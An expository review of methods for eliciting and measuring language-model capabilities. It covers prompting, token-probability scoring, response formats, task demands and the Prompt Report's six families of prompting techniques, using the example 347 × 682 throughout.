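# Taxonomies of capability elicitation methods for language models

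## What it means to elicit a capability from a language model

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Repeatedly running the program and adding a chosen token to the sequence produces text. After enough training, that text can be a translation, a proof or working software. Developers do not add these abilities one at a time, and they have no list of them when training ends. Evaluators usually learn what a model can do by giving it tasks, and the results depend a good deal on how they set those tasks. Capability elicitation is the work done after training to get a model to show an ability at the level an evaluation needs to measure.

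Government testers define elicitation in two slightly different ways. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes such experiments as attempts to unlock or enhance a trained model's latent abilities to understand its capability profile. The Institute looks for dangerous abilities, so it tries to find the most a model can do, since a skilled attacker may find whatever its tests miss. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gave a broader definition in its *Best Practice*, on which elicitation "does not always mean" a search for the upper bound. An evaluator testing a model for a customer-service application also has to elicit its abilities, but only to the level of ordinary use. The Network also warns that evaluators can underestimate a model if default settings hide an ability, and can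 overestimate it if they keep adjusting a prompt to the same test questions and get a score that will not hold on new ones.

### Capability and performance

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how closely a model's observed behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, while competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used them to separate a speaker's knowledge of a language from what the speaker says on a given occasion.

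Evaluators use "capability" to mean something close to competence, but they often use it loosely. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that researchers tend to credit a model with a capability when it does well on tasks that supposedly require it. The paper also gives a more precise definition, f|_A ≈ g, which reads "model f has capability g over domain A". For multiplication, g is the function that returns the exact product, and A might be all pairs of three-digit numbers. Under this definition, a model can have the capability over three-digit numbers but not over five-digit ones.

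The definition still needs to specify how reliably the model must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability that a model solves a given problem within a fixed amount of compute. The problem is out of reach if that probability is practically zero, and the model has the capability if it exceeds a chosen threshold δ, which keeps lucky guesses from counting. The right value of δ depends on the use. An attacker who can try a thousand times and notice when an attempt works can accept a much lower δ than an accountant who asks once.

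### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

A language model can multiply three-digit numbers if at least one way of asking, within the evaluator's reach, gets correct products from it. A success therefore shows that the ability is present, but showing that it is absent would require trying every such way of asking, which nobody has done. Repeated failures with one prompt are evidence only about that prompt. A hundred failures in a hundred independent tries put its success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, but put no limit on the success rate for a different prompt.

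The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation observed and the best that reachable elicitation would have produced. Write S(e) for the score under elicitation method e, E for the set of methods within reach and e₀ for the method the evaluator used. Then:

gap = max S(e) over all e in E − S(e₀)

Statistical noise aside, the improvement of any method over e₀ is a lower bound on the gap. Finding the true maximum would require trying everything in E.

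Misleading failures often have mundane causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in the software that extracts the answer. Other failures come from how the model takes in text. A model may receive "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) therefore compares miscounting the letters to a limit of perception and draws no strong conclusion about the model's reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf add limits on computation, which they compare to those of a student who fails to solve a problem in her head but solves it immediately with pen and paper.

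*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, any more than failing one disproves it. The model may have seen the answer in its training data, or it may have guessed. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, though it will almost never produce a correct six-digit product. Even repeated successes that are not due to memorization or luck only show what the model can do within the range tested. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), strong models did reasonably well on ordering problems of limited size, but they did not apply the same rule reliably when the problems were larger or were presented in a different but equivalent form.

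A weaker form of the asymmetry still holds. Once an evaluator has ruled out luck, leaked answers and help in the prompt, a success is hard to explain without the capability, whereas a failure has many possible explanations, only one of which is lack of ability. Someone could abuse this by excusing every failure, so that no evidence could ever show that a model lacks a capability. *Deflating Deflationism* sensibly requires the alternative explanation to be plausible, and better than the explanation that the capacity is missing.

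### The parts of a test

A test consists of a stimulus, a model, a response and a scoring rule. The stimulus is everything the model receives, including instructions, examples, images, tools and any environment it acts in. The response is what the evaluator records as the answer, which may be free text, a choice, a rating, a probability, an action or an internal state. The scoring rule turns the recorded response into a mark.

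The words "stimulus" and "response" come from psychology, and applying them to a program that predicts text needs an argument. Schlangen (2024) gives one in *LLMs as Function Approximators*. Technically, a model is a function from a token sequence to a distribution over next tokens, and with a sampling method it becomes a function from sequences to sequences. On that description, the output is only a continuation of the input. Developers then used more data and larger models, and trained the models further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Schlangen argues that the output of such a model is now related in meaning to its input in a stable way, so one can usefully read it as a response. For example, "Write a limerick about X" produces a limerick about X for almost any X.

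Schlangen divides a prompt into a task description in words, a set of example pairs (each with an optional comment on its quality) and a target instance. For a multiplication test, the description might be "Multiply the two numbers and reply with the product only", an example pair might be 214 × 305 and 65,270, and the target might be 347 × 682. The prompt without its target determines a function that takes any target and returns the model's answer. Schlangen calls this the prompt-induced function, f̂, and contrasts it with f*, the function the prompt writer intended. An accuracy score measures how well f̂ approximates f*. Elicitation by prompting then means keeping the model fixed and changing the task description to bring f̂ as close to f* as possible. Schlangen deliberately leaves open whether a prompt finds a function already in the model or constructs it on the spot, and the Institute's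 phrase "unlock or enhance" covers both.

The scoring rule deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes how Qwen3-8B worked out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It calculated both partial products correctly, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. Marking only the final answer would give the model zero, while marking each line would give it credit for the multiplication and show that the error was in the addition.

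### The means of elicitation

Most methods change the stimulus. Instructions specify the task and the answer format. Worked examples are solved cases of the same task included in the prompt. Evaluators call a prompt with such examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot. With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Tools are outside programs, such as a calculator or a web browser, that the model can call by writing a request. A scaffold, or harness, is software around the model that manages its context, tools and repeated calls.

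Other methods change what the evaluator collects. An evaluator with access to token probabilities, which the model computes before it picks a token, can read them without asking the model any question. Sampling draws several responses to one stimulus, which differ because the choice of tokens is partly random. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, at least one of fifty attempts will succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The scoring rule again determines whether that counts as solving the problem. The International Network notes that crediting any success among k attempts, taking a majority vote and averaging over attempts measure different things.

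Elicitation methods can also intervene in the model itself. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's internal signals while it runs. For example, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) took the average difference between the signals for a wanted behaviour and those for its opposite, scaled it, and added it at the fifteenth layer of a small Llama model.

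How well these methods work depends on the kind of model. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and it may follow a quiz question with another quiz question. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a base model unable to answer a test about false beliefs in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible completions. Chat-tuned models have had the further training in instructions and preferences that Schlangen describes, and a plain request usually suffices. Reasoning models have had additional training, typically fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and then reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems with checkable answers. They produce a long chain of thought unprompted, so a bare question tests them without one only if the evaluator switches the reasoning off. The evaluator can often also limit the length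 of the reasoning.

### One multiplication, asked four ways

Take the product 347 × 682, which is 236,654. An evaluator can pose it in at least four ways.

| Version | What the model receives | What a right answer shows | What else could explain a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | The question and a demand for the number alone | It can compute the product without written working | Confusion about the task or the format; too little computation before the answer |
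| Worked examples | The same, after several solved products | The same, with the task and format made plain | Too little computation before the answer |
| Written steps | A request for long multiplication, perhaps with a model solution | It can carry a procedure through many lines | A single slip in copying or adding |
| Calculator | The question and a calculator it can call | It can pass on the right numbers and report the result | A badly formed request to the calculator |

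Worked examples alone can raise a model's score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model got 19.8% of two-digit multiplications right with no example, 27.4% with one and 29.2% with several. The paper suggests that examples help the model adapt to the task, or at least recognise it.

Three-digit multiplication was still hard a few years later. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that ChatGPT solved 55% of such problems and GPT-4 59%. Some newer models do much better, even on four-digit problems. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave thirteen models ten worked examples and had them multiply four-digit numbers without written reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, with GPT-5.5 at 98.5%. They caution against reading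 these results as a ranking, because they could not control how each provider ran its model.

Written steps raise the score for a different reason, because they give the model room to work through the problem. Dziri and colleagues found that prompts with written-out solutions beat the bare question, but that the advantage disappeared as the problems grew. Such prompts also vary in how much help they provide. One in *Skills-in-Context* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) works through 184 × 67 by splitting 184 into 100, 80 and 4, splitting 67 into 60 and 7, multiplying each part of one number by each part of the other, and adding the six products one at a time to reach 12,328. It also includes the multiplication table for single digits. A model that succeeds with this prompt has shown that it can follow a procedure when the evaluator supplies both the procedure and the table.

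When Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication pairs, the model became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. The fine-tuning probably taught the model a narrow skill rather than eliciting an ability it already had.

When the model uses the calculator, an external program does the arithmetic. Schlangen treats tool use as one function composed with another, and holds that this does not materially change the underlying relation between prompt and answer. That seems right as formalism, but the score now measures the model and the calculator together. An evaluator who wants to know what a user could get done should prefer this score, but it is nearly useless for studying arithmetic inside the network.

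### What a classification of methods is for

Nobody can reproduce a result reported only as "the model scored 59% on multiplication". A taxonomy of elicitation methods gives evaluators headings for reporting what the model received, what counted as its answer and how they scored that answer.

The same headings show which results can be compared. GPT-4's 59% and GPT-5.5's 98.5% come from tests that differ in the number of digits, the worked examples and the control of written steps. The models have plainly improved over these three years, but the two scores can't show how much of the difference is due to the models rather than the tests.

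Classifying elicitation methods can also expose gaps. A table with kinds of stimulus along one side and kinds of response along the other will include combinations that nobody has tried, though there are good reasons not to try some of them. A list of capabilities does not show these gaps. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts what models do into 14 domains and 91 subskills, which helps evaluators decide what to test, but they could still test a single subskill in all the ways described above.

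No standard classification of elicitation methods seems to exist. The AI Security Institute says current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, and it calls for shared practices. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) finds that researchers rarely analyse steering in the same framework as fine-tuning and other established methods, although all of them change what a model does. Existing classifications serve different purposes, such as cataloguing prompts or checking a model for dangerous abilities, so they divide the field differently.

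## Response types: written answers, choices, ratings and probabilities

Schools and testing companies classified responses long before anyone tested a language model. Scalise and Gifford (2006), in *Computer-Based Assessment in E-Learning*, drew on 44 papers and book chapters to sort 28 kinds of test item by how tightly each one limits the answer. Their seven categories run from multiple choice, where the candidate only picks, to presentation, where the candidate performs or teaches. The product 347 × 682 could appear in any of them:

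| Category | A version for 347 × 682 |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The product is 236,654: true or false? |
| Selection or identification | Mark every expression in this list that equals the product |
| Reordering | Put these lines of a long multiplication in order |
| Substitution or correction | Find the wrong line in this solution and correct it |
| Completion | 347 × 682 = ___ |
| Construction | Write out a solution and explain each step |
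| Presentation | Teach the method to another pupil and answer questions |

Scalise and Gifford wanted test designers to make more use of formats between multiple choice and essays. They hoped these would be richer than multiple choice but still easy to mark, since computers in 2006 could mark multiple choice perfectly but essays badly. A drawback of more constrained formats is that test takers are more likely to guess the right answer.

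Language model evaluators face the same trade-off. A few lines of code can mark ten thousand lettered answers, while free text needs a person or a second model to read it. The ordering does not include probabilities, because an examiner cannot see how close a pupil came to ticking a different box. Evaluators can get that information for a language model from its token probabilities.

### Five ways to get an answer

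Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, took three response types from experiments on how people understand language: free production, forced choice and rating. They added a fourth that has no human counterpart, the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. Forced choice came in two versions, so they compared five methods:

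- Free generation: the model writes up to 50 tokens, and a researcher decides whether the text matches the correct option.
- String scoring: the model receives the question without any list of options, and the evaluator computes how probable each option is as a continuation.
- Label scoring: the prompt lists the options with labels such as A and B, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the labels.
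- Rating: the model rates each option separately from 1 to 5. The option's score is the average rating weighted by probability, Σ r × P(r).
- Embedding similarity: the evaluator picks the option whose embedding is most similar to that of the prompt.

The test items came from an earlier experiment with people and covered seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor, deceit and humour, with 20 to 40 items for each. Each item gave a short context containing a remark and offered two, four or five interpretations, one of which was the intended non-literal reading. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and text-davinci-002, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and Flan-T5-XL with 3 billion.

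The method changed the results a good deal. On text-davinci-002, free generation, string scoring and label scoring each did better than the others on some phenomena and worse on others. Llama 2 did poorly overall, especially under free generation and string scoring. Label scoring gave the best results for every model except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which did slightly better under free generation and also did better under string scoring. Tsvilodub and colleagues advise against ratings, which took more compute and didn't improve the results. Ratings did badly even though they had the advantage of being reported as each model's best result from four differently worded scales. Embedding similarity was generally worse too, but the embeddings for the OpenAI models had to come from a separate model, so that result is weak evidence about the two OpenAI models tested.

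Because string scoring and label scoring each allow several formulas, this one set of items gives eleven scores for every model. A researcher could report whichever score supports a claim, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest preregistration, or committing publicly to an analysis before running it. Their evidence comes from a single set of English items and models that are now very old, but it still shows that "the model chose the right option" doesn't fully describe a result.

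### Scoring an answer by its probability

Suppose a prompt q ends with a question and an evaluator wants to score a possible answer a, made of tokens a₁ to aₙ. The simplest score is the log probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

sum(a) = log P(a | q) = Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The length-normalised score divides this by the number of tokens:

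mean(a) = sum(a) / n

The corrected score subtracts the log probability that the answer has anyway, when the prompt does not contain the question. Writing q₀ for the prompt with the question removed:

corrected(a) = log P(a | q) − log P(a | q₀)

Tsvilodub and colleagues built q₀ by keeping the general task description and removing both the context and the question.

These scores can rank the same two answers differently. Let answer A be one token with probability 0.10, and answer B three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. For the corrected score, assume also that A has probability 0.20 without the question and B has 0.02. With natural logarithms:

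| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.10 | 0.08 | A |
| Summed log probability | −2.30 | −2.53 | A |
| Length-normalised log probability | −2.30 | −0.84 | B |
| Corrected log probability | −0.69 | 1.39 | B |

The last row depends entirely on the assumed figures. If A had probability 0.01 without the question and B had 0.04, the corrected scores would be 2.30 for A and 0.69 for B, so A would rank first.

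Each of the three scores has a known weakness. The sum gives the chance that the model writes exactly this answer, but each further token can only lower it, so it penalises long answers. Length normalisation removes that penalty but can reward padding. If B had a fourth token with probability 0.99, the probability of the whole answer would fall slightly, to 0.079, while its mean would rise from −0.84 to −0.63. The mean also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so it is awkward for comparing models. The corrected score helps when one option is a common phrase, but it can put far too much weight on rare ones. An answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets a corrected score of 6.9, although the model would hardly ever write it.

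The best approach is to choose options that make the formula matter less. Linguists use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They are about equally long and share nearly all their words, so most of the distortions cancel. When the options differ in length, the evaluator has to choose a formula and report it.

### Measuring a sentence and asking about it

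Evaluators can test a model's grammar by giving it "The keys to the cabinet" and checking whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. They can also quote the same words in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) calls the second kind of prompt metalinguistic because it asks for a judgment about language. A model that handled such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities either way, but training doesn't guarantee this.

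The study compared direct probability measurement with three metalinguistic prompts on four tasks. In the first, models predicted the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items made from news articles of March 2023, which were too recent for the models to have seen. In the second, they chose the more plausible ending in each of 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The third and fourth tested grammar with 735 minimal pairs. In one, the model judged each sentence separately, and in the other it was given both and chose the better one. The models were three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations.

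Direct measurement gave the best performance in nearly every case. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when the prompt was phrased as an instruction. Models that scored above chance on the grammar questions did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time. The direct scores for those two tasks are identical by construction, so the improvement came entirely from how the question was asked.

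Hu and Levy also checked whether the two approaches agreed item by item. For most tasks they took the difference in log probability between the better and the worse option under each method, and then correlated the two sets of differences. For word prediction they used the log probability of the true last word. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The averages over models and datasets were:

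| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Compare two words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judge one sentence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Compare two sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Agreement between the two methods falls as the task moves away from predicting the next word. On grammar the correlation was 0.2, which means one measure accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so the two were measuring largely different things. Hu and Levy conclude that a negative result from metalinguistic prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. Another group had made that kind of inference when it prompted GPT-3 for judgments about infrequent constructions and concluded that the model had a "critical lack of understanding" of even common words.

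The linguist Roni Katzir holds that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. As Hu and Levy read him, a fixed network given a fixed input always computes the same probabilities, so it cannot use more time to recover from a slip, as a person can. Hu and Levy instead propose identifying competence with the probabilities of strings, and performance with the answers to prompts. Katzir's premise is right for any single prompt, but it does not determine which prompt to use. The same fixed network gives conflicting results when its probabilities are measured after the bare sentence and after a question about it. The point about time is also less true now, since models that write out intermediate steps often correct what they would otherwise get wrong.

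Direct measurement isn't always the better test, though. In a small Mandarin Chinese trial with text-davinci-003, its accuracy on comparing sentences was 0.6, against 0.8 for metalinguistic prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model made mainly for English may score an isolated Chinese sentence poorly and benefit from the extra Chinese in the prompt. They also didn't test prompts with worked examples, which might well have narrowed the gap between the two methods in English.

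Their experiment compared probabilities throughout, though it is easy to misdescribe as a comparison of text with probabilities. Even for the metalinguistic prompts, they recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or of "1" and "2". They changed the stimulus, and with it the strings whose probabilities they compared. Label scoring and string scoring differ in the same way, because only label scoring shows the model all the options. In practice, it is hard to change the response type without also changing the stimulus.

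### The demand gap

Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for whatever a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Turning a multiplication into a story about shopping adds task demands without changing the arithmetic, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

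Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands hurt weak models more than strong ones. In its simplest form, the demand gap is:

demand gap = accuracy on the low-demand version − accuracy on the high-demand version

They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Pythia, OLMo and Llama 2, on two contrasts. The first compared forced choice (low demand) with production (high demand), using patterns in grids of digits and trick questions. In one trick question, the model must work out how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. The evaluator compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers in the forced-choice version, while the production version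 required the model to write an answer. They summed the log probabilities for the digit patterns and averaged them for the trick questions, whose answers differ in length.

This contrast keeps the stimulus nearly constant. The model computes the same probabilities after the question in both versions, and only how the evaluator uses them changes. A model may assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one and still write something else, because neither is very probable.

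The second contrast was between direct measurement (low demand) and metalinguistic judgment (high demand), as in the earlier study. Here the tasks were to predict the last word of a passage that makes sense only as a whole and to pick the grammatical sentence from a minimal pair.

For every task except word prediction, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds instead of raw accuracy. The log odds of an accuracy p are log(p / (1 − p)). A drop from 60% to 50% and a drop from 95% to 85% are both ten points, but the first is 0.41 in log odds and the second is 1.21. Raw accuracy makes gaps look small near 100%, so a smaller gap in a strong model could be an artefact, a problem that log odds largely remove. However, an accuracy of zero makes the gap in log odds infinite, as happened with Pythia 1B on the trick questions. Word prediction had no accuracy to convert, so they used the difference in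 log probability.

In all four tasks, the gap tended to shrink as models grew. Hu and Frank plot the gaps but don't tabulate them, so the direction of this trend is clearer than its exact size. There were exceptions to the trend, as the gap stayed roughly flat across Pythia's model sizes in three of the four tasks and across OLMo's on grammar. On the grammar task, neither family did much better than chance when asked which sentence was correct.

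They saw a similar pattern within a single model, OLMo 7B, when they tested ten checkpoints (copies saved during training) on the digit patterns and on word prediction. The low-demand methods gave better results earlier in training, and the direct measure of word prediction levelled off quickly while the metalinguistic one kept rising. When a model "acquires" an ability therefore depends partly on which response the evaluator records.

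Lucky guessing can explain some of the results for production and forced choice. A model that lacks the ability being tested will still get half of all two-option questions right by chance, but almost no open ones, so it will show a large demand gap with no hidden ability. On the trick questions, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but they gave still more probability to odd answers that were not among the options. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer and did not do better overall. The small models' preference is weak evidence of a masked capacity for reflection. The results on grammar and word prediction are better evidence for the claim, because both versions of the grammar test have the same 50% chance level and word prediction has no list of options to guess from.

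Forced choice can also be harder than writing an answer. Hu and Frank cite West and colleagues, who found that models did better at producing answers than at choosing among them. Some of the wrong options in that study were designed to be hard to reject, which may explain the difference. How demanding a forced-choice question is depends on the alternatives it offers.

Training on a response format can also affect scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that developers increasingly use knowledge of evaluation tasks when they train models, which distorts both comparisons between models and claims that abilities emerge with scale. This is not cheating, since developers can do it without using any test questions. But if only one of two models has been trained on lettered options, a test that uses them will partly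 measure that training. This matters less when comparing models of different sizes from the same family, as long as they had the same training data.

### Written answers and probabilities side by side

Evaluators can use both response types together. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) built CognitivEval, a testing system that collects both the written answer and the probability of the correct one. It also repeats every test with 30 variants of the prompt to average out the effects of wording. They ran five classic psychology experiments on six open chat-tuned models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families.

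When the correct answer is longer than one token, CognitivEval reports its perplexity, which is the length-normalised score in another form:

perplexity(a) = exp(−mean(a))

Lower is better. In the worked example above, A has a perplexity of 10 and B one of about 2.3.

One of the tests asked models to repeat a list of digits backwards. For Qwen2-7B, the perplexity of the correct sequence was higher at 30 digits than at 15 or 20, so the model was doing worse on the longest lists, but its accuracy was the same at all three lengths. Accuracy on a long exact answer cannot show this decline because an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as an answer with thirty.

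Probabilities also revealed an effect that single-letter answers alone would not have shown. In the flanker task, the model sees a string such as BBCBB and has to respond to the middle letter while ignoring its neighbours. All six models were nearly perfect when the neighbours called for the same response as the middle letter, but got only about 40 to 60% right when the neighbours called for the other response. Even when they answered correctly, the models tended to give the right letter a lower probability if the neighbours conflicted with it.

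Neither measure explains the failure. De Langis and colleagues say the models may be bad at ignoring distractions or may have trouble with the idea of a centre. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raise the same doubt about memory tests in which the model compares each item with one seen two or three steps earlier. A low score could reflect limited memory or a failure to understand the task.

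Choice tasks can reward a model for favouring one answer, as the memory experiment in CognitivEval shows. After seeing twelve lists of words, the models had to answer "Z" if a word had appeared and "M" if it had not. Qwen2-7B recognised 98.3% of the words that had appeared, about as good as the other models. But it was right about only 67.2% of unrelated new words, so some of its success on the old words came from a bias towards "Z". Averaging the scores on the two kinds of word gives about 83%. Hu and Levy used this average, known as balanced accuracy, for their yes-or-no questions, because a model that always says yes then gets 50%. For questions with numbered options, they ran each item in both orders, which cancels a preference for whichever option comes first.

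The models in CognitivEval date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The case for recording two responses does not depend on those scores. Recording both also takes little extra computation for anyone who runs the model on their own machines.

### What closed interfaces and reasoning models rule out

Many evaluators can't run the model themselves and have to use an interface controlled by the developer, which may return only text. Access varies by provider and can change at short notice. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface gave no token probabilities for its chat models at the time. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also stopped returning the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that after they finished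 their work, OpenAI switched off both models they had used, so nobody can fully repeat the work.

An evaluator with a text-only interface can estimate some probabilities by sampling. If a model answers "B" in 10 of 100 attempts, its probability of answering "B" is about 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03. Averaging ratings over many samples approximates the probability-weighted rating. Sampling works for letters, numbers and other short answers, but not for minimal pairs, because a particular sentence may have a probability of one in a trillion and so would not appear in any realistic number of samples.

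Reasoning models pose a different difficulty, even when their weights are public. de Langis and colleagues excluded GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 because their method reads probabilities at specific points in the response. They also left out reasoning models because the original experiments rush people to keep them from deliberating.

When a model writes a chain of thought c before its answer a, the probability of the answer is a sum over every chain that it might have written:

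P(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(a | q, c), summed over all chains c

Evaluators cannot compute this sum exactly because there are far too many chains. Reading the probability of the answer at the end of one chain gives only P(a | q, c), which is usually close to 1 because the chain has already stated the result. Suppose a model reaches 236,654 in 70% of its chains and always gives the result it reached as its answer. The probability of 236,654 would be about 0.99 after a chain that reached it and almost 0 after one that didn't. To estimate the 70%, the evaluator has to sample many chains and count how many reach 236,654. Reading the probability straight after the question avoids this sampling, but it tests the model without its reasoning.

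| Response type | What the evaluator needs | With a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Text | Works normally |
| Choice, written as a letter | Text | Works normally |
| Rating, written as a number | Text, and several samples for an average | Works normally |
| Probability of a label | Token probabilities at the point of the answer | Reflects one chain of thought unless averaged over many |
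| Probability of a given string | Token probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies | Leaves out the reasoning |
| Embedding or other internal state | The weights, or an embedding service for the same model | Depends on the point in the chain where the evaluator reads it |

A text-only interface therefore leaves only the first three rows available, plus whatever sampling can recover of the fourth. Those rows cover most of the ordering that Scalise and Gifford describe for human test-takers. The measurements lost are the ones that were possible only because the test-taker was a program.

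### Probabilities are not what users see

A sceptic could reply that the loss is small, because chatbot users don't see the probabilities of sentences the chatbot did not write. A capability that shows up only in probabilities might therefore seem not to matter in practice.

An evaluator interested in ordinary use should test written answers, produced with the settings that users will have. A correct forced choice is weak evidence of usefulness, because the model may still be very unlikely to write the chosen answer. If the right answer has probability 0.02 and the listed wrong answer has 0.01, the evaluator marks the item correct, but a user who asks once has a one in fifty chance of getting the right answer. Hu and Levy themselves accept that prompting is useful. It is the only way to obtain open-ended answers, and some questions are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such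 as which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical.

The objection fails when the evaluator wants to know what the model could be made to do. In the example just given, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of including the right answer, which may be enough for someone who can recognise it. Probabilities of 0.02 and one in a trillion both look like failure to a person who reads a single response, but they carry very different risks. Hu and Frank also found signs of an ability earlier in training with low-demand measurements than with written or metalinguistic answers, so a developer who watches only what users would see may notice the ability late.

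## Prompt types: the Prompt Report's six families

An evaluator who can't change a model can still change its prompt, and researchers have published many ways to do so. In *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) collected 58 text prompting techniques and sorted them into six families. *The Prompt Canvas* (2024), another review, calls it the most comprehensive article in the literature it covers, and *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, bases its outline on the six families. Schulhoff and colleagues wanted to give developers and researchers a shared vocabulary and help them choose a technique, not to classify ways of measuring a capability, so an evaluator has to check whether the families separate what matters in a test.

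### How the search produced 58 techniques

The Prompt Report searched three databases of research papers with 44 keywords about prompting and found 4,247 distinct records. Human reviewers labelled 1,661 papers, mainly by whether each proposed a new technique. Two reviewers independently read 300 of these and agreed on 92%. GPT-4 classified the rest, and the two steps together left 1,565 relevant papers. In a comparison with 100 human labels, 89% of the papers GPT-4 accepted were relevant, but it found only 75% of the relevant ones. The search may have missed a fair number of papers, though a well-known technique would usually appear in more than one paper.

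Schulhoff and colleagues also limited the classification to prompts made of ordinary tokens that come before the answer. This rules out fill-in-the-blank prompts and "soft" prompts (trained vectors that need not correspond to any word). They excluded techniques that update the model's weights and techniques that work for only one task. Fine-tuning and activation steering are therefore outside the classification.

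### The six families

The multiplication from earlier can illustrate all six:

| Family | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The prompt has instructions but no solved examples | "You are a careful accountant. What is 347 × 682?" |
| Few-shot | Solved examples come before the question | "214 × 305 = 65,270. 184 × 67 = 12,328. 347 × 682 =" |
| Thought generation | The model writes out reasoning before its answer | "What is 347 × 682? Let's think step by step." |
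| Decomposition | The model splits the problem and solves the parts | "List the smaller products needed for 347 × 682. Do not work them out yet." |
| Ensembling | The evaluator collects several answers and combines them | The step-by-step prompt above, sent ten times, keeping the most frequent answer |
| Self-criticism | The model checks its own answer | "You gave 236,554 for 347 × 682. Find any mistake and correct it." |

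Zero-shot techniques mostly change the wording of the request. They may assign the model a role, specify a style, add an emotional appeal or repeat the question. Another technique has the model rewrite the question without its irrelevant details and then answer the new version.

The Prompt Report lists six choices in designing a few-shot prompt, which are the number of examples, their order, the balance of answers among them, whether those answers are correct, their format and their similarity to the test question. On some tasks, changing only the order moved accuracy from below 50% to above 90%. Wrong answers in the examples sometimes do little harm, which fits the idea that examples mainly help a model recognise the task. An evaluator who reports only that a test was "few-shot" omits choices that can change the score substantially.

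The thought generation family includes chain-of-thought prompts. Decomposition prompts explicitly divide the problem into sub-problems. In least-to-most prompting, for instance, the model first lists the sub-problems, then solves them one at a time in later prompts that include the earlier answers. In tree-of-thought prompting, the model proposes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the better ones.

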